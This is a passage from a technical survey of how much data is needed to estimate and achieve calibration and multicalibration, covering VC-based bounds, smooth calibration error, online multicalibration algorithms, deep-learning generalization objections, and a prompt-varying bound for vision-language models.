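| Accuracy | 738 | 2,120 |
| Smooth calibration error | 7,913 | 16,644 |
| Binned ECE, 15 bins | 10,715 | 16,241 |
| Error within each of ten bins that holds at least a tenth of the cases | 14,530 | 31,281 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 14,023 | 36,128 |

In every row, a class a thousand times larger requires at most about three times as much data. These are all upper bounds from particular proofs, so small differences between rows are weak evidence of which quantity is harder to estimate.

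### Infinite classes and the ratio argument

For an infinite class, VC theory does not apply directly, because it compares averages under one distribution. Shabat and colleagues get around this by rewriting the conditional probability as a ratio. They assume that predictors output values from a finite set V, and they treat each value v as its own interval. Then

> c(f, U, v) = Pr[y = 1 and f(x) = v | x in U] / Pr[f(x) = v | x in U] − v.

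Both probabilities are now taken over the whole group U, which is the same for every predictor. The numerator and the denominator are each the average of a yes/no function, so VC theory can bound the error in estimating them uniformly over the entire class.

This requires a measure of size for predictors with more than two output values. The graph dimension of a class is the largest k for which there are k points, each with a reference value, such that for every subset of the points, some predictor matches the reference values on exactly that subset. It equals the VC dimension when predictors have two outputs. Suppose, for example, that each forecaster announces 20 percent below one cut-off on a barometer-like scale, 80 percent above a higher cut-off, and 50 percent in between. The days with a forecast of 50 percent form an interval, and intervals shatter two points but not three, so the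 graph dimension of this class is 2.

Suppose the class has graph dimension d. For any fixed v, the functions "f(x) = v" then have VC dimension at most d, because any set they shatter satisfies the definition above with v as the reference value at every point. The functions "f(x) = v and y = 1" also have VC dimension at most d. They all equal 0 on any case with y = 0, so a set they shatter contains only cases with y = 1, where they equal the functions "f(x) = v".

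It remains to pass from the two probabilities to their ratio. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true numerator and denominator, with p₂ ≥ ψ, and let q₁ and q₂ be their sample versions. If both estimates are within η = ψε/3 of the truth, then

> |q₁/q₂ − p₁/p₂| = |(q₁ − p₁) − (p₁/p₂)(q₂ − p₂)| / q₂ ≤ 2η/(ψ − η) ≤ ε.

The first inequality holds because p₁ is at most p₂ and q₂ is at least ψ − η. The factor ψ in η is expensive. At ε = 0.05 and ψ = 0.1, the two probabilities have to be accurate to a sixth of a percentage point. Since VC theory needs a sample of order d/η², and only a share γ of the cases may belong to the group, the final bound has order

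> (d + log(G·|V|/δ)) / (ε²ψ²γ),

where |V| is the number of possible forecasts. For predictors with continuous outputs, an evaluator can round each forecast to a multiple of λ, which changes the calibration error by at most λ. The graph dimension then depends on λ as well as on the class, and Shabat and colleagues give this as their reason for stating the theorem for finite sets of forecasts.

### The lower bound and its gaps

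Shabat and colleagues also prove that some classes need a sample of order

> log(1/δ) / (ε²ψγ).

The proof uses a single predictor that outputs 1/2 + ε on a share γψ of the population. The true frequency there is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, so a close estimate would tell two biased coins apart, which takes order log(1/δ)/ε² tosses. Only a share γψ of the sample consists of tosses. (The theorem is worded as if it held for every class, but a class that contains only a constant predictor escapes it, since all of its forecasts fall into one category.)

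The lower bound confirms the factors 1/ε² and 1/γ, but it has 1/ψ where the upper bound for infinite classes has 1/ψ², and it does not depend on the size of the class.

The class size does matter, as Shabat and colleagues expected, and the fair-coin argument for accuracy can be adapted to show this. Suppose that d equally likely inputs together make up a share 2ψ of the population and that their outcomes are fair coin flips. The class contains every predictor that outputs 1/2 on some of these inputs and 0 everywhere else, so it has graph dimension d and 2ᵈ members. For any sample, one of these predictors outputs 1/2 on exactly the half of the d inputs with the highest observed frequencies of outcome 1. Its true calibration error at 1/2 is zero, but its measured error for large d is about 0.28·√(d/(nψ)), which falls below ε only when n exceeds about 0.08·d/(ψε²). A factor of d in the sample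 size, or of log M for a finite class of M predictors, is therefore unavoidable.

The extra power of ψ, on the other hand, comes from the proof. Ordinary VC bounds allow the same error for rare and common events, but the observed frequency of an event with probability ψ has a standard deviation of at most √(ψ/n), which is much smaller than 1/√n when ψ is small. *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019) contains a theorem that uses this. Its appendix considers conditional probabilities Pr(A | B) for all events A and B from two classes of VC dimension at most d. With probability at least 1−δ, every sample estimate misses by at most

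> √(k₀/m), where k₀ = 1000·(d·ln(8n) + ln(4/δ))

and m is the number of sampled cases in B. For calibration, A is the event y = 1 and B is a category. An interesting category contains about nγψ cases, so the required sample has order (d·log n + log(G·|V|/δ))/(ε²γψ). This replaces 1/ψ² by 1/ψ at the price of a factor log n, and it matches the lower bounds up to that factor.

Some logarithmic factor in the sample size is unavoidable. Let the population consist of 1/ψ equally likely inputs with fair-coin outcomes, and let each predictor output 1/2 on one input of its own and 0 on the rest. This class has graph dimension 1, but the largest error among the 1/ψ observed frequencies is typically about √(ln(1/ψ)/(2nψ)). Keeping that error below ε therefore requires a sample size at least of order log(1/ψ)/(ψε²).

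These results establish the order of growth but don't give a usable sample size. With d = 10, ten possible forecasts, one group and the running values, the theorem's constant of 1,000 gives a sample size of more than 900 million.

### Borrowing bounds from learning theory

The ratio argument uses VC theory only to estimate two probabilities, and other tools can do the same job. Rosenberg, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Multicalibration Uniform Convergence Bounds*, turn this into a general recipe. Let m(ε, δ) be a sample size at which a standard bound guarantees estimates within ε for the whole class, inside whichever group is hardest. Then a sufficient sample size for the categories is

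> (2/γ)·m(ψε/3, δ/(4G·|V|)).

The factor 2/γ ensures that each group receives enough cases, and the smaller tolerance ψε/3 comes from the lemma on ratios. With the VC bound, the recipe reproduces the result of Shabat and colleagues. Rademacher bounds extend it to classes whose VC dimension is infinite or too large to be useful, such as support vector machines with a radial kernel, or neural networks whose weight matrices have limited size. When m grows as 1/ε², the recipe contains the factor 1/ψ², so it has the same slack in ψ.

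One of the paper's applications does not deliver the uniform guarantee. For data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly with a margin, the paper uses a bound that grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². That rate applies to finding one classifier with few errors, but the uniform guarantee has to cover every classifier in the class, and most of them are wrong on part of the data. Estimating the frequency of positive outcomes among the cases that one of these classifiers labels positive takes order 1/ε² samples, as estimating a coin's bias does.

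The recipe implies that larger classes need more data. Rosenberg and colleagues compared this with experiments on three datasets: 48,842 census records labelled by income, about 7,200 criminal defendants in Florida labelled by whether they reoffended within two years, and 202,599 photographs of celebrities. They trained linear support vector machines and neural networks with 1,000 hidden units on all three, and radial-kernel machines on the first two. For every combination of group sizes in the training set, they drew 25 random splits into training and test data. They plotted the measured calibration error of each category against its frequency in the test set.

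The errors were less scattered for more frequent categories, as the theory predicts. But the neural networks, which have by far the largest bounds, appeared to converge fastest. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the known bounds for neural networks being loose.

The experiments are weak evidence about calibration. The classifiers output labels instead of probabilities, so the calibration error of a category is just the error rate among the people in a group who receive a certain label. Each split also produces a new classifier, so the scatter in the plots mixes real differences between classifiers with sampling error, while the bounds concern only sampling error. Rosenberg and colleagues also judged the speed of convergence by eye.

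### Smooth calibration error over a class

Smooth calibration error is the largest average of w(f(x))·(y − f(x)) over weights w that change gradually, so it avoids conditioning on f(x). In *Smooth Calibration Error* (ICLR 2026), Futami and Nitanda prove a bound in which the only measure of complexity is that of the predictor class, and the weights add just a constant multiple of 1/√n.

Their proof uses a ghost sample and random swaps, as the proof for accuracy does. For a fixed predictor, consider the smooth error on one sample minus the smooth error on the other. Swapping every pair reverses the sign of this difference, so its average over the coin tosses is zero, even though each of the two errors involves its own search for the best weights. One swap changes the difference by only order 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality keeps it small. No union bound over weights is necessary. A union bound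 over the predictors remains, and for an infinite class it runs over a cover. If N(r) predictors suffice to come within r of every member of the class, the error has order

> r + √(ln N(r)/n)

for any choice of r.

Futami and Nitanda then refine this by chaining over many radii, but the proof has a weak step. Chaining requires that, for two predictors at distance r, the difference between their smooth errors varies by only order r/√n from sample to sample. This fails for the constant forecasts 0.5 and 0.5 + r when the outcomes are fair coin flips and r is much smaller than 1/√n. Their measured smooth errors differ by about +r or −r, depending on whether the observed frequency is above or below 0.5, so the difference varies by order r, which is √n times too large.

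A direct covering argument repairs this by treating weights and predictors together. Take two weight functions w and w′ that differ by at most s everywhere, and two predictors f and f′ that differ by at most r everywhere. Then

> |w(f)(y − f) − w′(f′)(y − f′)| ≤ |w(f) − w′(f)| + |w′(f) − w′(f′)| + |f − f′| ≤ s + r + r.

The middle term is at most r because w′ is 1-Lipschitz. So pairing every representative of the weight class with every representative of the predictor class covers all the scores at radius s + 2r. The number of pairs is the product of the two covering numbers, so the complexities of the two classes, measured by the logarithms of their covering numbers, add.

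The weights contribute little to that sum. A 1-Lipschitz function on [0, 1] stays close to a path on a grid of spacing s that goes up, down or straight ahead at each of about 1/s steps. There are about 3^(1/s) such paths, so the logarithm of the covering number has order 1/s. In chaining, the step at radius 2⁻ⁱ then contributes an error of order 2⁻ⁱ·√(2ⁱ/n). The sum of 2^(−i/2) over i = 1, 2, 3, … is about 2.4, so the total is a constant times 1/√n. Chaining over the combined class of weights and predictors therefore leads to a bound of the same form as Futami and Nitanda's, although they remark that this class, which the usual chaining bounds would involve, is typically much richer than the predictor class alone. For a class of predictors that depend smoothly on d bounded parameters, the sample size has order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², as for accuracy.

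The Lipschitz condition is essential because, with weights that jump, as in binned ECE and cutoff calibration error, two nearly identical predictors can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Take the class of all functions with values between 0.499 and 0.501. Each is within 0.001 of the constant forecast 0.5, so its measured and true smooth errors are each within 0.002 of the constant's. Estimating the constant's smooth error only requires estimating a frequency, so 872 samples are enough to estimate the smooth error of every function in the class within 0.05 at 95 percent confidence. For cutoff error, however, if the inputs form a continuum and the outcomes are fair coin flips, then for any sample the class contains a predictor that outputs 0.501 on the sampled positive cases and 0.499 everywhere else. Its measured cutoff error is about 0.25 and its true cutoff error is at most 0.001, however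 large the sample is.

### What this yields for training methods

A uniform bound gives a guarantee for a trained predictor when its smooth error on the training data is small. Futami and Nitanda therefore ask when common training methods make this error small. They study methods that reduce the cross-entropy loss step by step. On each case, the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's output before conversion to a probability is f(x) − y, the quantity that calibration error weights and averages.

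Gradient-boosted trees add one decision tree at a time, each aimed at the remaining errors. After T rounds, the smallest training smooth error among the rounds has order 1/T, so about 1/ε rounds and a sample of order 1/ε² (up to logarithms) bring the true smooth error below ε. The theorem assumes that the trees have at least as many levels as the data have features, and its sample size contains the factor 2^depth. With 20 features, this factor is at least about a million, so ε = 0.05 requires at least about 420 million cases before logarithms and constants. Trees in practice are usually much shallower, and Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that shallow trees are often well calibrated.

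Kernel boosting adds smooth functions from a fixed family instead of trees. The guarantee covers both the smooth error and the misclassification rate, with about 1/(ρ²ε²) rounds and a sample of order 1/(ρ²ε⁴). It requires some function in the family to separate the positive training cases from the negative ones by a margin of at least ρ. More rounds reduce the training error but enlarge the set of functions that training can reach, and this trade-off produces the fourth power of ε. Sufficiently wide neural networks with one hidden layer behave similarly. One choice of width and step size gives a sample of the same order, 1/ε⁴, and a wider network needs only order 1/ε², again up to logarithms.

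The margin assumption restricts these two results more than the sample sizes do. The proofs bound the smooth error by the average of |y − f(x)| on the training data, which the margin allows to become small. As with the upper bound on ECE, this average stays large for uncertain outcomes such as rain, unless the predictor has memorized the training cases. The theorem on trees does not use this bound and needs no margin.

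Uniform bounds also ignore how the training method uses its data. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, replace the size of the class by a measure of how much the trained predictor reveals about its training data. They arrange 2n cases in n pairs and let a coin decide which case of each pair goes into training and which into validation. Let J be the information, in natural units, that the predictor's outputs on all 2n cases carry about the coin tosses once the cases themselves are known. For multicalibration error, measured as the worst weighted error over all groups and weights, the average difference between the validation and training values is at most

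> 2·√(2J/n).

The worst group on the training data may not be the worst group on the validation data, so the usual information bounds for averages do not apply. The proof again uses the fact that swapping the two samples reverses the sign of the difference. If training selects one of 1,000 fixed predictors, J is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. In that case, 22,105 training cases keep the average difference below 0.05, regardless of the number of groups.

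That figure concerns only the difference between two samples, and the measured error can be wrong in the same way on both. If every bounded function is allowed as a weight, a calibrated predictor can have a measured error near 1/3 on both samples, as in the earlier example. To reach the true error, Futami and Fujisawa separately compare validation data with the population for a fixed predictor, and the size of the collection of groups and weights matters again in that comparison.

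## The cost of finding a calibrated predictor

Uniform convergence ensures that the measured error of every predictor in a class is close to its true error, but both can be large. Suppose it rains on half of all days, unpredictably, and the class contains two forecasters, one who always forecasts a 10 percent chance of rain and one who always forecasts 80 percent. Their calibration errors are 0.4 and 0.3. A sample of 738 days is enough to estimate both errors to within 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, because it is enough to estimate the frequency of rain that closely. The evaluator learns only that both forecasters are poorly calibrated.

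A class can also be too rich for measured calibration error to be a reliable guide. Suppose the inputs form a continuum and the class contains every function from inputs to [0, 1]. For any sample, some predictor in this class outputs 1 on the sampled wet days, 0 on the sampled dry days and 1 on all other days. Its measured calibration error is zero and its true error is 0.5. The class also contains the constant forecast of 50 percent, which is perfectly calibrated but usually has a measured error above zero. An evaluator who picks the predictor with the smallest measured error can therefore easily pick a badly calibrated one. Shabat and colleagues also use the class of all predictors to illustrate this failure.

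Minimizing the measured calibration error finds a well-calibrated predictor if the class contains one and is small enough for uniform convergence. As with accuracy, the chosen predictor's true calibration error is within 2ε of the smallest in the class. For 1,000 predictors and the smooth calibration error, 16,644 samples are enough to bring it within 0.1 of the smallest.

### When a small loss brings calibration

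Training usually minimizes a loss and ignores calibration. Write p*(x) for the true probability E[y | x], and q(x) for the frequency of positive outcomes among all cases with the same prediction as x. The excess squared loss of f over the best possible predictor p* splits into two parts:

> E[(f(x) − y)²] − E[(p*(x) − y)²] = E[(f(x) − q(x))²] + E[(q(x) − p*(x))²].

The excess squared loss is the sum of the squared calibration error and the loss from giving the same prediction to cases with different true probabilities. Neither part is negative, so the ECE is at most the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.0025, for example, keeps the ECE at or below 0.05. A low ECE does not guarantee a low excess loss. If half of all days are predictably wet and the rest predictably dry, a constant forecast of 50 percent has no calibration error but an excess loss of 0.25.

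Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a more general bound that also covers logarithmic loss and calibration within groups. The average calibration gap over the groups is at most 4·√(excess loss/κ), where κ depends on the loss function and equals 1 for squared loss. For squared loss, the argument above reduces the 4 to 1. For a single group with a share s of the population, the bound is 2·√(excess loss/(κs)), which is ten times larger for a group with 1 percent of the population than for the whole population.

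The benchmark predictor uses each person's group as well as x, so a predictor without access to the group can have an excess loss that no amount of data removes. In the earlier example, men have a 20 percent risk and women a 40 percent risk, and the best prediction without any information about the patient is 30 percent for everyone. Its excess loss is 0.01, and the square root, 0.1, is its calibration error for each sex. Restricting the class of predictors can have the same effect. Of the two rain forecasters above, the one who says 80 percent has the smaller squared loss, 0.34, but the best possible loss is 0.25. The excess is 0.09, and its square root, 0.3, is the calibration error.

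If the class contains p*, minimizing the loss finds a calibrated predictor quickly. On each case, the loss of f minus the loss of p* equals (f − p*)² + 2(f − p*)(p* − y). The second term is noise that shrinks as f approaches p*, so even small differences in loss show up quickly. By Hoeffding's method, the chance that f's loss on n samples is no larger than that of p* is at most exp(−0.393·n·E[(f − p*)²]). For a class of 1,000 predictors that includes p*, a union bound shows that with 10,068 samples, the predictor with the smallest sample loss has an ECE of at most 0.05, with 95 percent confidence.

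This result doesn't contradict the theorem that no sample size suffices to estimate ECE, because the result assumes that p* is in the class. Data cannot generally confirm that assumption. As Gopalan and Hu observe, a large loss may mean that the outcomes are random or that they follow a pattern too complicated for the class, and the loss doesn't show which.

The square root in the bound is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues construct cases where the class contains the best predictor and minimizing the loss reduces the excess loss to order 1/n, but the calibration gap is still of order 1/√n with constant probability. No other learning algorithm that picks from the class does better.

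They also trained logistic regressions to predict income on four fifths of the census records that Rosenberg and colleagues later used. In every tenth of the score range, the groups' 95 percent intervals for the true frequency overlapped, even when the model did not use the group attribute. The gap between groups shrank as the training set grew. However, opposite errors within the same tenth would cancel out.

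### A fixed list of groups

A learner that assumes nothing about the distribution can still achieve plain calibration with 738 samples, by always announcing the measured frequency of rain. Multicalibration rules out some of these empty solutions. For the task of finding a multicalibrated predictor, the usual measure of error is

> MC(f) = max over groups g of the sum over forecasts v of | E[(v − y)·1{x in g and f(x) = v}] |.

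This measure weights each group's error by the group's size, so errors in small groups count for less than they do under the guarantee for categories in the previous section.

If the list of groups is fixed, the number of samples needed remains of order 1/ε². The groups divide the population into cells, one for each combination of memberships, and the learner can output the measured frequency in each cell. Ten overlapping groups create up to 1,024 cells. If the cells are equally common and the outcomes are fair coin flips, the measured frequencies differ from the true probabilities by about 0.4·√(1024/n) on average, which falls to 0.05 at about 65,000 samples. Each additional group can double the number of samples needed.

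### Why more groups cost 1/ε³

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) shows that if the number of groups may grow as fast as some fixed power of 1/ε, then order 1/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are necessary and sufficient to find a predictor with MC(f) ≤ ε with probability at least 2/3. The lower bound needs only about log⁴(1/ε) groups, so growth at that rate is enough to raise the exponent from 2 to 3.

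The lower-bound proof encodes a long message in the true probabilities and shows that any multicalibrated predictor reveals it. The construction uses m equally likely inputs, where m is of order 1/ε divided by a logarithm. The inputs are ordered and grouped into pairs, with true probabilities that rise from pair to pair. The first input in each pair has a publicly known probability. The second has either the same probability or one higher by γ, depending on a hidden bit. The probabilities lie between 1/4 and 3/4, and γ is 1/(16m). For m = 16, the known probabilities are 0.25, 0.266, 0.281 and so on, and each hidden bit adds either 0 or about 0.004 to the second probability in its pair.

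The next step shows that, on such a staircase, predictions with small multicalibration error must be close to the truth. The true probabilities rise from left to right, so a forecast value v is too high on an initial stretch of the row and too low after it. If we give errors a plus sign on that stretch and a minus sign beyond it, nothing cancels, and the total is the average distance between v and the truth. But the stretch depends on v, while MC(f) adds up the errors of all forecasts for one group at a time. The proof therefore has to build the plus-minus patterns for every v from the same few groups.

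It does so by splitting each stretch into blocks whose lengths are different powers of two. The first 13 inputs, for instance, are a block of 8, a block of 4 and a block of 1. For each block length, every block receives a sequence of order log³ m plus and minus signs, chosen so that the sequences of different blocks are nearly uncorrelated. Each position in the sequence defines two groups, the blocks with a plus there and the blocks with a minus. Combining these groups with the signs of one block's own sequence gives 1 on that block and almost 0 on the others. About log⁴ m groups are then enough to reproduce every pattern to within 1/4, and it follows that

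> average distance between prediction and truth ≤ 6·(1 + log₂ m)·MC(f).

The hidden messages come from a code in which any two messages differ in at least an eighth of their bits, so the corresponding staircases are at least γ/16 apart on average. If MC(f) is at most γ/(384·(1 + log₂ m)), the predictions are within γ/64 of the true staircase. The nearest staircase in the code is then the true one, so the whole message can be recovered from the predictor.

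Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed to find such a predictor. Nobody can reliably identify one of N possibilities from data that carry much less than log N of information. The number of messages is exponential in m, so identifying one requires information of order m. Two staircases differ by at most γ at any input, so each sample carries information of order at most γ². The learner therefore needs order m/γ² samples, which is order m³, or 1/ε³ up to logarithmic factors.

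The constants in this proof make the theorem purely asymptotic. The construction requires m to be at least 16, which corresponds to a tolerance of about two millionths when the probabilities are between 1/4 and 3/4. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound at ε = 0.05.

### Reaching the bound one case at a time

The upper bound comes from online forecasting, in which an algorithm outputs a probability for one case and receives the outcome before the next. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses an algorithm that Georgy Noarov and three colleagues published in 2025. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives a related algorithm that is easy to describe in simplified form.

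The algorithm announces only K equally spaced values between 0 and 1. For a new case, it gives each value v a number c(v) between −1 and 1, positive if past forecasts of v were too high in the groups that contain this case and negative if they were too low. If c(0) is not negative, it announces 0, which cannot make an overestimate worse. If c(1) is not positive, it announces 1. Otherwise c changes from negative to positive between two neighbouring values, and the algorithm picks one of the two at random, with probabilities that make the average of c(v) zero. Whatever the outcome y, the average of c(v)·(v − y) is at most half the grid spacing. c(v) gives more weight to groups with larger accumulated errors, which limits the largest of these errors.

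To obtain a predictor for new cases, we save the rule as it stood before each of the T training cases. For a new case, we choose one of the T saved rules at random and follow it. Every rule was complete before the algorithm saw the next training case, so that case tests the rule as fresh data would, and no uniform convergence over a class of predictors is necessary. A union bound still has to cover each group combined with each choice of signs for the K forecast values. The total error has order

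> 1/K + √((K + log G)/T)

for G groups. When G is at most a power of 1/ε, taking K near T^(1/3) makes the error of order T^(−1/3) up to logarithms, which gives the 1/ε³. Tracking the constants for 1,000 groups and ε = δ = 0.05 gives about 209,000 samples and 38 forecast values. Halving the tolerance raises the number to about 1.44 million, nearly seven times as many.

Earlier methods had much higher exponents. Converted to this measure of error, the original 2018 algorithm needs order 1/ε⁷ samples. Online algorithms by Varun Gupta and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε⁴ in 2022, and two later approaches based on game theory had the same rate. These methods apply the same error limit α to each of about 1/ε forecast intervals. The total error can reach α/ε, so keeping it to ε requires α to be ε², which takes order 1/α², or 1/ε⁴, samples. The 2025 algorithm instead bases each interval's limit on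 the square root of the number of cases that fall there, so rarely used intervals contribute little. The only earlier lower bound above the obvious 1/ε² was order 1/ε^2.5, which Isaac Gibbs and Ryan Tibshirani proved for deterministic predictors.

### Removing the randomness

The predictor behind the April upper bound is randomized, so two identical patients could receive different risks. Drawing one prediction at random for each input and reusing it would prevent this, but can destroy calibration. Noarov and Roth give an example with two equally common inputs, which we can take to be two types of day, one always dry and the other always wet. A forecaster announces 1/3 on two thirds of dry days and 2/3 on the rest, and announces 2/3 on two thirds of wet days and 1/3 on the rest. It rains on a third of the days with a forecast of 1/3 and two thirds of the days with a forecast of 2/3, so the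 forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster instead uses only one of these two values for each type of day, the ECE is at least 1/6.

Fixing the coins is harmless if every input is rare, because the errors average out. If an input is frequent, the learner can estimate its true probability. With order 1/ε³ samples, however, the first approach works only for inputs that make up less than about ε³ of the population, and the second only for those that make up more than about ε. Noarov and Roth handle the inputs in between with confidence intervals. They use a separate part of the sample to compute an interval for each input's true probability, which is narrow if the input appears often and covers all of [0, 1] if it appears at most once. The online algorithm may then predict only values near the interval. Forecasts therefore vary less for more common inputs, and fixing the coin adds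 less error. The resulting predictor is deterministic and needs order (1/ε + log G)/ε² samples up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound. The best earlier rate for deterministic predictors was about 1/ε⁶.

Randomized predictors do need less data than deterministic ones for calibrated multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement. It requires calibration over the whole population, but within each group only that the average forecast be close to the average outcome. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that when the number of groups is a fixed power of 1/ε, randomized predictors achieve this with order 1/ε^2.5 samples, while deterministic ones need order 1/ε^(8/3), again up to logarithms. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 samples and about 215,000, compared with a million for full multicalibration.

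The predictor needs less data because of how it rounds its forecasts. Rounding to the nearest of K values gives an error of order 1/K. The predictor instead rounds at random, for example sending a forecast of 34 percent to 30 or 40 percent so that the average stays at 34. The days with a final forecast of 40 percent then include some forecasts rounded up and others rounded down, which have errors of opposite signs. With a suitably chosen grid, these errors nearly cancel, and the total error drops to order 1/K². The predictor can then use fewer forecast values, which take less data to control.

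Methods in industrial use have weaker guarantees. Multicalibration gradient boosting, which companies run at web scale, repeatedly trains small models on the remaining errors and feeds the current prediction back in as an extra input. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, measure its error by how strongly the residuals y − f(x) correlate with each of p small models. For the logarithmic loss and small models that respond smoothly to the current prediction, they bound the true error with n samples by order (p/n)^(1/6), up to logarithmic factors. The sample size in this bound grows as 1/ε⁶ for tolerance ε, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by 64. The bound also requires the number of training rounds to grow as (n/p)^(1/3). In their experiments, the method needed held-out data to decide when to stop.

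## A bound for vision-language models

Guarantees for a whole class of predictors weaken as the class grows, and neural networks form enormous classes. A modern network often has far more weights than there are training cases and can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly, so bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity give no useful sample size. Yet the same networks predict new cases well when the labels are real. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that uniform bounds can fail to give a useful guarantee even when they cover only the networks that the training procedure returns.

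### The objection from deep learning

Their simplest example is a linear classifier with more weights than training cases. Each case has a label y, +1 or −1, and an input in two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m and m is the number of training cases. The noise part has D random coordinates that are independent of the label, and its squared length is about 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that improves the fit. This step sets the signal weights to 2mu and the noise weights to the sum of the training cases' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

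On a new case, the signal adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation about 32·√(m/D). When D = 256m, this standard deviation is 2, so the classifier gets about 2 percent of new cases wrong. On a training case, the noise adds a further 32 in the right direction because the weights contain that same noise vector, so the classifier gets every training case right.

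If we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training sample, the score that the classifier trained on the original sample gives the right answer drops to about 4 − 32 = −28, and it gets every case wrong. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform guarantee may exclude a fraction δ of all samples, so if δ is at most 1/4, it covers both the sample and its reversed version for at least half of all samples. The classifier trained on such a sample has a true error of about 2 percent but a measured error of 100 percent on the reversed sample. No uniform guarantee can therefore have a tolerance below about 0.98, even though the class contains only accurate classifiers.

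Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the new points. They conjecture that training finds boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training points. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, two published bounds increased with the training set size m, roughly as m^0.68, while the test error fell as m^−0.43.

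The failure depends on the guarantee being two-sided. In the linear example, the measured error is far above the true error, which is harmless if only an upper limit on the true error is needed. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not apply to one-sided bounds, but they know of no standard technique that is purely one-sided. In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020), Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro confirmed that two-sided bounds fail for linear regression with more weights than cases. They then showed that, among predictors that fit the sample exactly and have small weights, the worst true error can be bounded tightly enough to prove that the smallest-weight predictor approaches the best possible one. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) proves an upper bound that Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro had conjectured for predictors with larger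 weights.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies uniform convergence to a stand-in for the trained predictor. In linear regression, the stand-in is the predictor that the same method would produce if the outcomes contained no noise. These stand-ins have uniformly small estimation errors, and the paper separately bounds the difference between the stand-in and the trained predictor.

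This is consistent with the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if it has uniform convergence. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain one algorithm's success on one distribution. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that when parameters far outnumber data points, a bound that assumes nothing about the algorithm or the distribution is far from tight in some cases. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still cites this objection and calls uniform-convergence bounds vacuous at practical scale.

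The objection applies to networks judged on the data they were trained on. With 2,120 fresh cases, an evaluator can still estimate the accuracy of 1,000 finished networks, regardless of how many weights each network has.

### Varying only the prompt

Thompson shrinks the class by keeping the network fixed. A vision-language model such as OpenAI's CLIP contains one network that turns an image x into a list of D numbers, z(x), and another that turns a text into a list of the same length. These lists are called embeddings, and the model scales each to length 1. To sort medical images into N diseases, a user writes a short description, or prompt, of each disease. If the prompts have embeddings p₁, …, p_N, the model computes

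> s_j(x) = α·⟨z(x), p_j⟩ and π_j(x) = exp(s_j(x)) / (exp(s₁(x)) + … + exp(s_N(x))),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, α is a fixed scale, and π_j(x) is the predicted probability of disease j. The class consists of all classifiers that different prompts produce.

These probabilities change gradually with the prompts. Since z(x) has length 1, moving every p_j by at most r changes each score by at most αr and each probability by at most αr/2. The squared error of the prediction for one disease therefore changes by at most αr. Thompson writes L for the maximum rate of change of this error, so L = α here. In OpenAI's released CLIP models, α is about 100.

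If the prompts vary in only d directions, a finite set of representatives comes close to every possible choice, and the union bound covers the representatives. Thompson concludes that a sufficient sample size has the form

> n ≥ c·(N·d·log(L/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

for an unspecified constant c. The number of weights in the network does not appear, and neither does D.

With 20 diseases, d = 20, L = 100 and ε = 0.05, the leading term is about 1.2 million before multiplying by the constant. For the squared error, we can make the constant explicit. At most (1 + 2/r)ᵈ points are needed to come within r of every point in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. With r = 0.00001, replacing a prompt with the nearest of these points changes the sample average and the true average by at most 0.001 each, which leaves 0.048 of the tolerance for sampling error. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose one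 point per disease is at most 400·ln(200,001), or about 4,882, so Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 gives a sufficient sample size of about 1.06 million images. Chaining would replace log(L/ε) with log L, but it would introduce its own constant.

Thompson writes that medical researchers often have 100,000 to 200,000 images with text, and that uniform convergence is possible at this scale under appropriate assumptions. The explicit bound supports this at ε = 0.05 only when N·d is at most about 75. For two diseases in 20 dimensions, about 107,000 images are enough. For 20 diseases in 20 dimensions, 200,000 images guarantee a tolerance of about 0.11. These are upper bounds, so fewer images might suffice, though the theorem doesn't prove this. Thompson reports no experiment and no measured value of d or L. A rougher rule, which Thompson labels heuristic, gives L²d/ε², or 80 million images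 at these values.

The argument also needs conditions that the paper does not state or satisfy:

- The scores must have a limited range. The cross-entropy loss, which Thompson includes, can reach about 200 when α = 100. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 40,000 times as many samples as for a score between 0 and 1.
- The prompts must lie in a flat subspace or on a surface of limited size. Low dimension alone is not enough, since a one-dimensional curve can wind through the sphere until it passes close to every point.
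- Accuracy does not change gradually, because a tiny change in a prompt can alter which disease has the highest score. A counting argument can replace the cover here. The prompts in d dimensions produce at most about (en/d)^(Nd) patterns of right and wrong answers on n images, and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem then gives about 20 million images for the example.
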